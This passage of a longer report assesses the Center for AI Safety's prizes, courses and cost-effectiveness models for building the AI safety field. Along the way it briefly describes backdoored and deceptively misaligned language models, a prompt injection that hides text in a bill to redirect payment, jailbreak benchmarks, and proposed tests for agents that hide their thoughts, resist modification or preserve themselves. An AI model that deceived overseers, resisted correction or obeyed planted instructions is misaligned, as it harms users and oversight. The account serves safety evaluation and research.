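The organisers worded the condition for the award in two ways. On LessWrong they asked only for an adequate explanation of how the work related to existential risk. A sceptic might have met that condition with a careful argument that her anomaly detector had no bearing on extinction. The version in the ML Safety Newsletter referred to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. It is broader in one way, because it includes catastrophes that civilisation could survive, but it seems to leave less room for the sceptic, who would have to explain how her work reduces a risk she doesn't believe in.

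The same issue advertised a contest with a more neutral question. The Future Fund, a charity backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI. It wanted outsiders to scrutinise those assumptions, so people who thought the danger exaggerated could enter without misrepresenting their views.

The size of the workshop award also affects what it could have bought. The Center later modelled the costs and benefits of the event, and estimated the number of people who would compete for a prize with the help of a simple formula:

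expected award = prize money / number of contenders

If 50 authors competed for the risk-analysis money, each could expect $1,000 on average. That is good pay for an afternoon of writing, and most authors in the small survey about the 2020 impact statements had spent less than two hours on theirs. But it is far too little to fund six months of research on a different problem. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, but even with ten competitors the average would be $5,000, which wouldn't buy much of a doctoral student's time. A researcher might also have wanted the prestige of an award, though she could get that from a best-paper prize without writing about catastrophic risk.

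Hendrycks and Mazeika first posted their guide to x-risk analysis on 13 June 2022 and posted its seventh version ten days before the workshop's deadline. An author who first came across the idea in the guide had less than four months to choose a problem, run the experiments and write them up. Some people produce workshop papers that quickly, but adding an appendix to a project already under way would have been much easier.

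In its model, the Center assumed that people who entered the workshop would not do significantly more relevant research for it than they would have done otherwise. It expected any benefit to come later, from a small shift in what they studied next. People who knew the programme made this judgement without measuring the effect. But organisers have a strong incentive to believe that their prize inspired new research, which makes the Center's more modest assumption somewhat more credible.

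### The appendices

The Center gave the risk-analysis awards to researchers who wrote their analysis in an appendix. The winners' names are not readily available, and the awards don't appear in the Center's reviews of 2023 and 2024. Without the names, nobody can read the winning appendices alongside the main texts or compare the winning papers with accepted papers that had no appendix, so it is unknown whether the analysis influenced the winners' research.

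The non-technical framework for alignment among individuals, organisations and nations, which included an x-risk sheet, was evidently one of the fifteen papers described above. The researchers were already writing about alignment, so the sheet could do little to redirect their work.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, a paper from the Center's circle, introduced Autocast, a benchmark that measures how well models predict events. In the existential-risk sheet in its appendix, Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that automated forecasting could help legislatures, regulators and company managers make better decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and therefore the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. They also list highly persuasive or manipulative AI among the hazards that the work directly counters.

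The ML Safety Newsletter later advertised a forecasting contest based on Autocast, with $625,000 in prizes. This time the stated reason was that forecasts of conflicts, pandemics and economic indicators help to shape policy. One sample question was whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 kilometres before 2023. The same benchmark questions fit both this justification and the existential one, which suggests that the existential argument was an addition to the research.

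Hendrycks, however, had already included tools for political decision-makers in his 2021 agenda, so he probably had some version of the argument in mind before the project started. That reasoning could have influenced his choice of subject, even though the form came too late to do so. The same may be true of other authors who were already worried about existential risk. But an appendix written in September couldn't have guided a project that began in March if its author had never thought about the issue.

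One workshop winner can be identified, but the award was for best paper. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won it for a method that discourages side effects in reinforcement learning. The method penalises an agent according to a measure of the agent's impact, while still letting it complete its task. Side effects were among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. The university's short notice doesn't mention existential risk, but a computer science department announcing a prize has little reason to, so the omission is weak evidence about the paper itself.

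### A contest that didn't ask for belief

The Trojan Detection Challenge, also at NeurIPS 2022, offered researchers $50,000 for working out which of the neural networks supplied by the organisers contained Trojans. The organisers had designed the Trojans to evade detection because they wanted to know how hard such hidden functionality is to find.

Consider a network that reads road signs correctly unless a stop sign has a particular sticker on it. A contestant who doesn't know about the sticker can't find it by trying every possibility. Even a sticker of only 3 × 3 pixels, with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, could have

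256²⁷ ≈ 10⁶⁵

different patterns, before she considers where it might go. She needs a method that looks for traces in the network's internal numbers, or for an unusually small change that produces the same wrong answer on many images. Because the organisers know which networks contain Trojans, they can check her answers objectively.

The ML Safety Newsletter presented the challenge without mentioning existential risk or treacherous turns, which Hendrycks and Mazeika thought Trojans resembled. A security researcher could enter because she liked puzzles or wanted the money, and her entry would be just as useful to someone worried about deceptive AI.

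The challenge returned in 2023 with a new track on red-teaming large language models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 125 teams made more than 3,400 submissions. That is about 27 per team, so most submissions were repeated attempts. The Center's review of the year doesn't list the prize money, and the number of teams in 2022 doesn't seem to be public.

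The challenge was better suited than the workshop award to directing work to a chosen problem. Entrants had to work on Trojans, whereas a workshop author could take almost any safety paper and explain its relevance afterwards. Even so, the Center assumed in its model that an academic who entered the 2022 challenge had a 50 percent chance of already working on relevant Trojan research. It also thought that a high share of participants were engineers.

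The challenge cannot show whether researchers will write about catastrophe, because entrants did not have to. A team could win without having heard of the treacherous turn. The turnout of 125 teams is good evidence that a prize for a respectable technical problem attracts people, which both the Center's supporters and its critics expected.

### From benchmark ideas to SafeBench

In its 2022 contest, the Center for AI Safety sought ideas for benchmarks, an ordinary technical product, but explicitly wanted ones that would advance research to reduce existential risk. It referred entrants to Woodside and Hendrycks's list of open problems for examples. It promised to award at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the submissions were good enough. The judges were Hendrycks, Collin Burns and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

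Entrants to the benchmark contest needed only a brief write-up explaining how someone could build the benchmark. The workshop award was for an explanation attached to a paper, whereas the contest introduced existential risk while researchers were still deciding what to make. This made the contest a good way to test whether explicit framing can draw out work that wouldn't otherwise exist.

One LessWrong commenter responded with eleven suggestions, including benchmarks for an agent's tendency to break out of a simulation, hide its thoughts, resist changes and preserve itself. Most suggestions were a sentence long, and a few would be very hard to build. The list shows that people will think about catastrophic failures when asked, but many people on LessWrong already did so, and a list from a computer vision conference would have been more informative.

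It is unclear what came of the contest. Its money came from a programme of the Future Fund, which collapsed with FTX in November 2022. Someone asked in the comments whether the contest would be cancelled and was told it hadn't been. Another reader later asked about the outcome and got no reply. Oliver Z, who posted the Center's job advertisements and course announcements on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that "the competition was no longer funded" after the collapse. He may have meant this contest, but he didn't identify it. Submissions were due to close in 2023, and the Center's review of that year lists no benchmark winners.

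SafeBench opened on 25 March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a different funder from the 2022 contest's. It used the same four categories as that contest: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. But in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Center for AI Safety asked for benchmarks that "empirically assess AI safety" and didn't mention existential risk, though the phrase would have put off few readers there.

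The Center carried one idea from the x-risk sheet into the SafeBench rules, which required entries to distinguish clearly between safety and capabilities. This requirement corresponded to the questions about capabilities in the second half of the sheet. The rules had no equivalent of the sheet's questions about existential hazards and large-scale loss of life.

| Call | What entrants had to produce | Existential risk mentioned? | Prize money |
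|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS workshop risk-analysis awards, 2022 | An explanation of how a paper relates to existential risk | Yes | $50,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | A way to find hidden behaviour in networks | No | $50,000 |
| Autocast forecasting contest, 2022–23 | Better predictions of world events | No | $625,000 |
| Benchmark ideas, 2022–23 | A short proposal for a benchmark | Yes | $100,000 to $500,000 |
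| SafeBench, 2024–25 | A finished benchmark, or a thorough write-up with code | No | $250,000 |

The two benchmark contests are the closest comparison, and the explicit focus on existential risk clearly weakened between them. The Center dropped the subject from its main prize for researchers, but it did not steadily retreat from it across all its work. Most of the technical contests in the 2022 newsletter already left existential risk out, and the Center became more outspoken to the public in 2023, when it published its statement on extinction.

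The announcement doesn't explain the change, so any explanation is a guess. Schmidt Sciences may have preferred different language, or the Center may have decided that an argument about extinction would discourage good engineers. The Center may also have thought the argument less necessary after ChatGPT had made advanced AI a common topic.

### The work SafeBench rewarded

By the end of 2024, 120 researchers had registered for SafeBench. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that judges assessed nearly 100 submissions on how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily its measurements could be evaluated.

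| Winner | What it tests | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | How well language models do 40 professional-level hacking tasks | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data, with 97 tasks and over 600 security tests | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | How vulnerable language models are to different kinds of Trojan | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web software | $20,000 |
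| JailBreakV | Whether jailbreaks written for text also work on models that accept images | $20,000 |
| Poser | Whether a detector can pick out deceptive models from their internals, using 324 pairs of models | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What models know about themselves, with over 13,000 questions | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Whether models can find and correct errors in biological lab protocols | $20,000 |

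Several of these papers would fit easily in the 2022 call. Each pair of models in Poser has one that is consistently aligned and one that is deceptively misaligned, so a detector that tells them apart does roughly what people would need to do before a treacherous turn. BioLP-bench measures an ability that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Center got work relevant to catastrophic risk without asking for it in those terms.

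It is harder to show that the prize caused any of the work. SafeBench excluded benchmarks released before the contest opened, but a team could have worked on its benchmark for a year, published it the day after the opening and entered. The Center told researchers who had already written a paper on their benchmark to submit that paper. With 100 submissions, the prize money averaged $2,500 per entry, which is very little for a project the size of Cybench or AgentDojo. Many entrants would probably have built their benchmarks anyway.

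Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) describes AgentDojo as a joint project of the company and ETH Zurich. They released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that December. Papers for a December conference are usually due by early summer, only a few months after SafeBench opened. Some of the work had probably begun before the competition opened, though the announcement gives no starting date.

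AgentDojo tests whether an AI assistant can finish a user's task while under attack, and whether the attack succeeds. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay a bill that contains hidden text telling it to send the money elsewhere. Invariant Labs sells products for securing AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to study this problem. It writes about keeping AI systems aligned with human values and preventing malicious use, but doesn't mention extinction or any similar disaster.

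Cybench has a somewhat closer connection to severe harm. Andy Zhang, then a Stanford law student also pursuing a doctorate in computer science, designed the concept and built the first version of the code. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* traces the project to the question of how well AI handles real-world cybersecurity. The team adapted its tasks from contests that train and test human security experts, and divided each into smaller steps so that researchers could see where a model fails. Zhang said that the team had wanted from the start to make something the community would use, given the importance of AI safety. That motive sounds sincere, but it isn't a statement about existential risk. The article gives no start date for the work.

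Cybench also complicates the Center's theory that researchers would make progress on safety by competing to improve their benchmark scores. A higher score on Cybench means that a model is better at hacking, so it would be a bad idea to offer a prize for the highest one. The benchmark is still useful as a warning, and has been used that way by Anthropic and by government institutes in the United States and Britain.

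The Center gave BackdoorLLM its first prize for comparing many ways of planting Trojans in language models. The Center's account of the work emphasises current vulnerabilities and future defences. Trojans had appeared in the 2021 agenda, then in two Trojan challenges and then in SafeBench, and at each stage researchers could study them as a security problem.

### Later workshops and socials

The Center continued to organise conference events, but there is no sign that it repeated the risk-analysis awards. Its summary of a December 2024 NeurIPS workshop it ran on the safety of AI agents reports that 34 of 51 submissions were accepted, but doesn't mention prizes. The British government's AI Security Institute announced a panel on agent safety with the Center at NeurIPS 2025, and in 2026 the Center co-hosted a workshop with FAR.AI on methods for verifying AI systems. A short annual review could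 easily omit a small award, but the 2022 awards were the first of their kind and took up half the workshop's prize money, so the Center would probably have mentioned them if they had become a tradition.

Socials required even less commitment. The NeurIPS 2022 social took place at the New Orleans convention centre, and Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* lists it under David Krueger and Orpheus Lummis. Krueger had co-written the 2020 report on "Human Existential Safety" that the Center's first agenda cited discreetly. The invitation, *ML Safety Social NeurIPS 2022*, was similarly discreet, welcoming anyone interested in AI safety to a semi-structured meetup where they might meet people who had read their papers.

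The Center helped organise two socials in 2023, at NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, and roughly 300 researchers attended each. In 2024 it organised two more, at ICML and ICLR, with an estimated attendance of over 200. These figures are hard to interpret as signs of interest in catastrophic risk, since attendees did not have to write anything. When the Center estimated attendance at the 2022 social, it tried to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes, which would include people who had come only to socialise.

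The evidence on writing about catastrophe comes almost entirely from one workshop. The Center gave awards for risk analyses there, so at least some researchers wrote about existential risk when offered money. The short deadline, the modest expected reward and the Center's own assumptions all make it more likely that they were explaining research they would have done anyway. The evidence does not include the share of accepted papers with a risk analysis. If only a few had one, even $50,000 was not enough to get most authors at a safety workshop to write about catastrophe.

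## Whether students on the course became more concerned

The Center's teaching offers better evidence about what people believe than its prizes do, because one programme ended by asking students in a survey whether they had changed their minds. Those students had also spent weeks on the subject.

### The Introduction to ML Safety course

Hendrycks worked for eight months on Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course for people who already knew some deep learning. It has lectures, readings and assignments, like a university course, because the Center hoped universities would teach it. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* notes that most existing materials assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. The course's creators didn't want to assume this of machine learning researchers.

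| Unit | What it teaches | Where existential risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A review of deep learning | The first lecture previews potential existential hazards |
| Hazard analysis | The parts of a risk, models of accidents, extreme events | A disaster can exceed people's ability to cope |
| Robustness | Adversarial attacks, mathematical guarantees, rare events | Guarantees might rule out a treacherous turn in some situations |
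| Monitoring | Anomalies, calibration, transparency, Trojans, proxy gaming | Trojan research may produce ways to detect treacherous turns |
| Alignment | Honest models, machine ethics | Models that understand ethics could constrain other agents |
| Systemic safety | Forecasting, cyberdefence, cooperation between AI systems | Misaligned systems might spread through cyberattacks |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Arguments for the risk, specific hazards, the safety-capabilities balance | It is the subject of the unit |

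Students hear about existential risk early in the course, but they get the general argument for it only in the last unit. The course's *Schedule* puts the subject in the third lecture, alongside the risk equation. After that, most technical topics come with a sentence or two about how they might matter for much more powerful systems. A copy of the course description on Ecosyste.ms is more direct and presents all the technical topics as ways to reduce existential risks.

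The lecture on adversarial robustness shows how much work those sentences have to do. It covers certified robustness, in which researchers prove how a network will behave instead of testing it on examples. In the simplest version, they take an input x and prove that

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ r

where f is the network's answer and r is the largest change δ that the proof covers. A student can see why this would be valuable for a system that might turn on its operators, since a proof would apply even to situations nobody had tried. But r is usually small, and as with defences against tiny pixel changes, a treacherous turn would probably fall outside the limit. The lesson gives an unconcerned student a reason to find the mathematics important. It gives her much less reason to think that such a system will exist.

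In the final assignment, students look back over the course, and its creators encourage them to evaluate the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

### A review by one participant

An oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning took the course soon after its release, watching the videos and browsing the review questions. The engineer then wrote *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* for Refine, a programme for people developing new approaches to alignment. Woodside, who had helped to create the course, added replies.

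Before the course, the reviewer had thought AI safety was preoccupied with sudden leaps to superintelligence and abstract ideas about agency, and had seen little point in practical risk reduction if a superintelligence would exploit the slightest flaw. The course pleasantly surprised the reviewer, who recognised its accident models from engineering and liked the principle of using several imperfect barriers, each catching some of what the others miss. The reviewer concluded that practical work might not solve the "hard problem" but could buy time. Woodside replied that the course's creators believed there were many hard problems, which people would have to work on iteratively, rather than a single one.

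The reviewer responded favourably, but mostly to the idea that ordinary engineering could help. They already took the danger seriously and didn't report worrying more about it afterwards.

The reviewer mainly questioned how the lessons related to the danger. Much of the robustness unit concerned image classifiers, and the reviewer doubted that training them on rotated pictures would help anyone align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such methods could offer insight into what general robustness would require. The reviewer also couldn't see what forecasting tools or cooperation between AI systems had to do with ML safety. Finally, the reviewer wondered whether "safety" meant preventing misaligned AI or stopping criminals from hijacking ordinary AI. Woodside answered that the two concerns could overlap, because thieves might steal a model from a responsible developer and use it recklessly.

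A more technical objection concerned Trojans. The reviewer cited an account of deceptive alignment in which a system will deceive its trainers only if it has a goal that lasts from one training update to the next, knows that they are selecting it for some objective, and expects the threat of modification to end eventually. A planted Trojan requires none of these conditions, only poisoned training data. Woodside argued that Trojans and deceptive alignment both involve a model doing a particular thing in a very particular scenario, so methods for finding one might help find the other. That is a reasonable motive for the research, but students will learn little about whether deceptive AI is likely from a Trojan that a person planted.

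The reviewer also thought that adversarial robustness would make image classifiers more capable. Woodside pointed out that it tends to make them less capable. The reviewer had praised the lesson on the balance between safety and capabilities, one of the course's main themes, but still got a central example backwards. The reviewer had asked people to read such criticisms as showing how a participant might misinterpret the course, and this one was a misinterpretation.

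The existential risk unit disappointed the reviewer, who had hoped for a thorough account of how present systems might lead to a catastrophe and how the methods in the course would prevent it, but found brief arguments and the opinions of famous people. Weaponised AI was the most concrete danger in the course, and the reviewer found it harder to see how deceptive or persuasive AI would lead to existential catastrophe. Woodside said the unit was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the autumn.

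In the comments on the review, one reader defended the restraint on the grounds that the course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content. Too much emphasis on the risk could put off the second group or make them less likely to recommend the course, so fewer people would encounter the arguments. The reviewer replied that it might be better to remove the existential risk chapter than to include one that didn't properly engage with the arguments.

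I'd be wrong to generalise from one person, and this one was more sympathetic than the researchers the Center hoped to reach.

But if someone who had joined an alignment programme struggled to see how the lessons related to catastrophe, a doctoral student in computer vision could easily miss this too.

### ML Safety Scholars

The first large group to take the course was ML Safety Scholars, a program held in the summer of 2022. Its students went through the same lectures but also had readings about existential risk, which gave them much more help with that argument. The Center advertised the program on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups, and more than 450 people applied.

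Woodside planned a nine-week course but ran it for ten. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. Students had to confirm that they could spend 30 to 40 hours a week on the course, although many assumed this was an exaggeration.

Machine learning came first. Students spent two weeks on its basics and three on deep learning before they reached the safety lectures in week six. But the ML Safety Scholars curriculum also set readings for weekly discussions, and these brought in the dangers of AI much earlier:

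- In week one, students watched *We Need To Talk About A.I.*, a popular documentary in which the experts contradict one another. The Center raised every stipend by $4 to cover the cost.
- In week three, they read Woodside and Hendrycks on how the machine learning field works, and had to think of a strategy that could get more of its researchers to do safety work.
- In week four, they read parts of Holden Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century*, which argues that AI could make this century the most consequential in history.
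- In week five, they read Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and the *Unsolved Problems* agenda.
- In week eight, they read Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide to x-risk analysis, including the appendices.

Carlsmith's report takes the argument that power helps with most goals and applies it to systems that have advanced capabilities, can make plans and understand their strategic position. It contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. The reviewer had found this kind of step-by-step argument missing from the lectures.

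The discussion questions invited some disagreement. Students had to consider the claims that deep learning can't be deceptive because it is only matrix multiplication and simple functions, and that "power-seeking is just an anthropomorphism". They also had to choose the strongest criticism of each research area. Woodside later thought he should have included more counterarguments, such as the researcher Katja Grace's. He estimated that students spent only about two weeks on the safety lectures instead of three, because the deep learning material was so hard.

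### The exit survey

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey at the end. Forty-four said the programme had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The other 18 presumably hadn't changed their minds.

Before Woodside paid students their stipends, he required them to confirm on a separate, named form that they had filled in the anonymous survey. This gave every student a reason to respond without rewarding any particular answer. Some students also reported that the programme had reduced their desire to research AI safety, which suggests that they didn't feel obliged to flatter the organisers.

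Anonymity doesn't remove every pressure, though. Nearly half the graduates had spent more than 30 hours a week on the programme, and people who have put 300 hours into a subject have a reason to decide that it matters. The graduates also had to judge the programme's effect on their own beliefs, which people aren't especially good at. Woodside had no survey from before the programme to check their answers against.

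The survey also included a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Woodside presented the answers in charts and checked whether graduates who put it above 50 percent differed by gender, year of study or region. He reported no significant difference. Because he asked only at the end, even a very high average wouldn't show whether the programme had raised students' estimates, since a student whose estimate fell from 60 percent to 40 during the programme would still have looked worried.

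### How many changed their minds

Among graduates, 44 out of 63 is 70 percent. But 41 other students had dropped out, and nobody asked them this question in the exit survey. If d is the number of dropouts who also came to think AI safety more important, the share of all 104 entrants is

(44 + d) / 104

The share of all students who changed their minds is 42 percent if none of the dropouts did and 82 percent if all 41 did. If dropouts changed their minds half as often as graduates, about 14 of them did, and the share is about 56 percent.

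The reasons for leaving make both extremes unlikely. Thirteen dropouts mentioned personal, family or health problems, which are unrelated to the argument for AI safety, and some of these students had probably found it convincing. Another 12 wanted to spend their time on other things, as one would expect of students who weren't persuaded. Four never submitted the first assignment, so the programme can hardly have affected them, and eight had plagiarised.

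The larger problem is that 90 percent of graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the course. Sixty-six percent had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had completed a reading group such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. Only about six graduates were new to both, so even if all six were among the 44, about 38 of the 44 had encountered these ideas before.

This could make the result more impressive, because people who already think a problem is important have less room to become more concerned. It could equally mean that the Center selected students who were ready to agree. A student who has read a book on AI safety and then applies for a summer course on it may well have become more concerned over the same months by reading on her own. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

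The Center did have a possible comparison group in the roughly 350 applicants it turned down. It could have asked everyone the same questions at the application stage and again in the autumn, then calculated

effect = (change among students) − (change among rejected applicants)

This comparison would have removed any rise in concern that both groups shared. It would still have been imperfect, because the Center didn't choose its students at random, but it would have been much better than asking graduates to estimate the effect themselves.

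The survey also could not show which part of the programme changed people's minds. Reading Carlsmith in week five might have convinced a student before she had watched any safety lectures. To find out whether combining the technical lectures with the readings made a difference, the Center would need to give some students only the lectures and others both.

### The follow-up and the later cohorts

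Woodside called a future survey the "real test" of the programme and planned one for the spring. The Center doesn't seem to have published any results. He also wrote about improvements for the next ML Safety Scholars, but the programme did not run again. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis using models built for the Center, describes the programme as discontinued and replaced by Introduction to ML Safety, which the Center expected to be more cost-effective.

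The Center moved to a shorter format than ML Safety Scholars before FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* invited applications by 21 September for an eight-week version that took at least five hours a week and paid $1,000. The collapse can't explain that decision, but it may have made it harder to bring the summer programme back, because the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme had paid for ML Safety Scholars.

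The autumn course had an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced one for people who already understood the arguments about existential risk. Later cohorts ran from February to April 2023, according to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023), and from June to August. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* describes the summer cohort's target audience as anyone interested in an empirical research career in AI safety, so a survey of that cohort would have had much the same selection effect as the first.

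No survey of whether students became more concerned seems to be public. The Center for AI Safety's figure of about 100 people for its two 2023 cohorts counts everyone who took part, whatever they believed at the end, and so does its enrolment figure for the 2024 course. The Center doesn't appear to have published any figures on students' beliefs from 2025 or 2026 either.

The introductory track of autumn 2022 was probably the best opportunity to learn whether the course could make newcomers worry about catastrophe, since the Center had separated it from the track for people who already knew the arguments. Without results from that track, the evidence that the Center's teaching increased concern comes only from the 44 graduates of one summer. Their answers make it likely that the programme strengthened the concern of some students who had already come across the subject, but the group included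 only about six newcomers, far too few to show how the programme would affect other people new to the subject.

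## Whether professionals changed what they worked on

Established researchers leave a public record of their work, so it should be easier to tell whether they changed topic than whether a student changed her mind. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety released cost-effectiveness models of several field-building programmes, most of them its own. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the 2022 workshop, the social and the Trojan Detection Challenge, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers ML Safety Scholars. These models are the Center's most explicit statement of how much it expected such programmes to change people's research, though many of the numbers are guesses, as the modellers pointed out.

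### What the models count

The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research by a scientist of average ability, working now and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The modellers add up each participant's work over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = total over 60 years of (research labour × type of researcher × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

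The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

Several of these terms give some research hours more weight than others. The Center considered an hour of Trojan research worth ten hours of robustness research, so Trojans have a relevance of 10. A professor's hour counts as ten hours of a research scientist's time, and an engineer's or doctoral student's hour counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. One professor therefore counts as much as 100 doctoral students. After the students graduate, their average weight rises to about 0.67, because some of them will become scientists or professors.

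Even with accurate numbers, the models would measure only changes in research topic, because the formula has no term for belief. A security researcher who takes up Trojans for the prize money adds as many QARYs as one who has started to fear deceptive AI. A professor who becomes worried about AI but stays in image recognition adds none.

The modellers introduce the arithmetic with a made-up programme. It costs $100,000 and takes in 100 researchers who would otherwise spend their careers on topics of no relevance to safety. Afterwards, each has a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Ignoring discounts, each researcher is worth

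0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs

and the whole group is worth 60. Dividing by the cost in millions of dollars gives

60 / 0.1 = 600 QARYs per $1 million

The result would be the same if the programme converted one researcher for life and had no effect on the other 99.

### The assumed shift in research

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modellers believed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already spending half their research on relevant Trojan problems. They gave the other half a relevance of 0.1, a tenth of robustness. The average before the challenge was therefore

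0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

They then assumed that the challenge moved 2 percent of these people's later research to Trojans:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15

Half of that 2 percent would have gone to Trojans anyway, so the share of research on Trojans rises only from 50 to 51 percent. The modellers said this could mean that everyone changes a tiny amount or that a very few people change topic completely. They expected no lasting change among the many engineers who entered.

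The models assume that the workshop and the social each raised average relevance by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in the long term. The modellers thought it plausible that the awards for existential-risk appendices contributed to the workshop's effect, along with the ordinary ways a workshop influences people, but they didn't estimate the awards' contribution separately.

### How small shifts become large totals

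| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist to study Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student to study Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
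| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

On these figures, a meetup that cost about as much as a used car did more for safety research than a year of an outstanding scientist's work. The calculation behind this is quite simple. The model expects about 310 people at the social, and because so many are professors, they count as about 680 research scientists. If their average relevance rises by 0.0514 for 60 years, the benefit is

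680 × 0.0514 × 60 ≈ 2,100 QARYs

Adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and the lower value of later research then reduce this about 14-fold, to 150.

Most of that reduction comes from the time discount. The modellers value research a year from now 20 percent less than research today, because they think people who join a small, fast-growing field early have more influence on it. Research eight years away is therefore worth about 17 percent (0.8⁸) as much as research today. The discount lowers the estimates for student programmes most. The same adjustments reduced the estimate for ML Safety Scholars roughly 50-fold, from 340 QARYs to 6.4.

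The Scholars programme has the lowest score in the table, which the modellers attribute mainly to the relatively small change they expected in what its students would go on to study. It also has the best evidence of changed minds, since 44 of 63 graduates said they had come to think AI safety more important. QARYs would therefore be a misleading measure of concern about AI safety.

Direct funding works in the opposite way from the social. The modellers imagine a scientist ten times as able as the average, who moves from irrelevant work to Trojans for a year:

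1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs

Discounts lower this to 84. The assumed effect on the scientist's choice of topic is about 100 times the largest effect among the three conference programmes. But producing it costs $500,000, whereas the Center paid about $15 per participant at the social, $200 at the workshop and $300 in the challenge.

Weighting researchers by type widens the gaps between the conference programmes. This step roughly doubled the estimates for the social and the workshop, because a professor counted as ten scientists. It cut the Trojan challenge's estimate from 120 QARYs to 45, because an engineer counted as a tenth of a scientist.

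This reasoning is sound in principle. A professor can influence what a whole group of students works on, and a cheap event that nudges hundreds of careers may well be a bargain. But the benefits of the social and the workshop are proportional to the assumed shift, so if there was no shift, there was no benefit, however many professors came. The challenge would still have a little value, because people had to study Trojans to enter. If a scientist is funded directly, somebody can at least check whether they spent the year on Trojans.

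The modellers also estimated the effect of a workshop with $75,000 less prize money. It would cost $35,000 and produce 250 QARYs, compared with 360 for the real one. The extra $75,000 therefore bought an estimated 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That still looks more cost-effective than funding a scientist directly, but it is less than half the workshop's overall rate. In the model, prize money helps by attracting contenders, and each additional dollar attracts fewer.

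### Where the guesses came from

The modellers estimated the 2 percent shift rather than observing it. They asked people with experience of the programmes what participants had been working on and how the programmes might have changed it, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" in a footnote, and recommends that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. The models' assumptions in general were mostly second-hand, and came from "a short moment of thought" before later adjustments.

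The relevance scores are just as uncertain. The modellers also considered a hypothetical prize for work on making AI systems averse to power, a topic they gave a relevance of 100. They assumed the same 2 percent shift in research topics and reduced the prize money by $15,000. The estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, almost 19 times that of the Trojan challenge. An alignment theorist who thought Trojan research missed the main danger would give it a score much lower than 10, and could reject the challenge's result while accepting every assumption about the participants. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views of relevance could produce final results that differ more than a thousandfold.

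The 2023 models treat Trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, but when Hendrycks and Mazeika roughly rated both areas a year earlier, the product of their ratings was only twice as high for Trojans. The Center may have had good reasons for a higher figure, but with the same 2 percent shift, a relevance of 2 for Trojans would have made the challenge's long-term benefit about a fifth as large.

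One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum ran the published code to find out how a social could be so effective. In the output, attendees' average relevance rose from 0.206 to 0.2574, or about 25 percent. The benefit was 0.49 QARYs per attendee, equivalent to nearly six months of a research scientist's work on robustness. The reader found this surprisingly large for a social, but acknowledged that the Center might know of an especially valuable collaboration that began there. No one appears to have replied to the question.

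The reader traced the increase to a single line of code, which in effect calculates

(0.2 × 3 + 2/10 × 100) / 400 ≈ 0.05

The reader took this to mean that 103 attendees had each gained 0.2, and asked where the number came from. The line also divides by 400 attendees, although the model's average is about 312.

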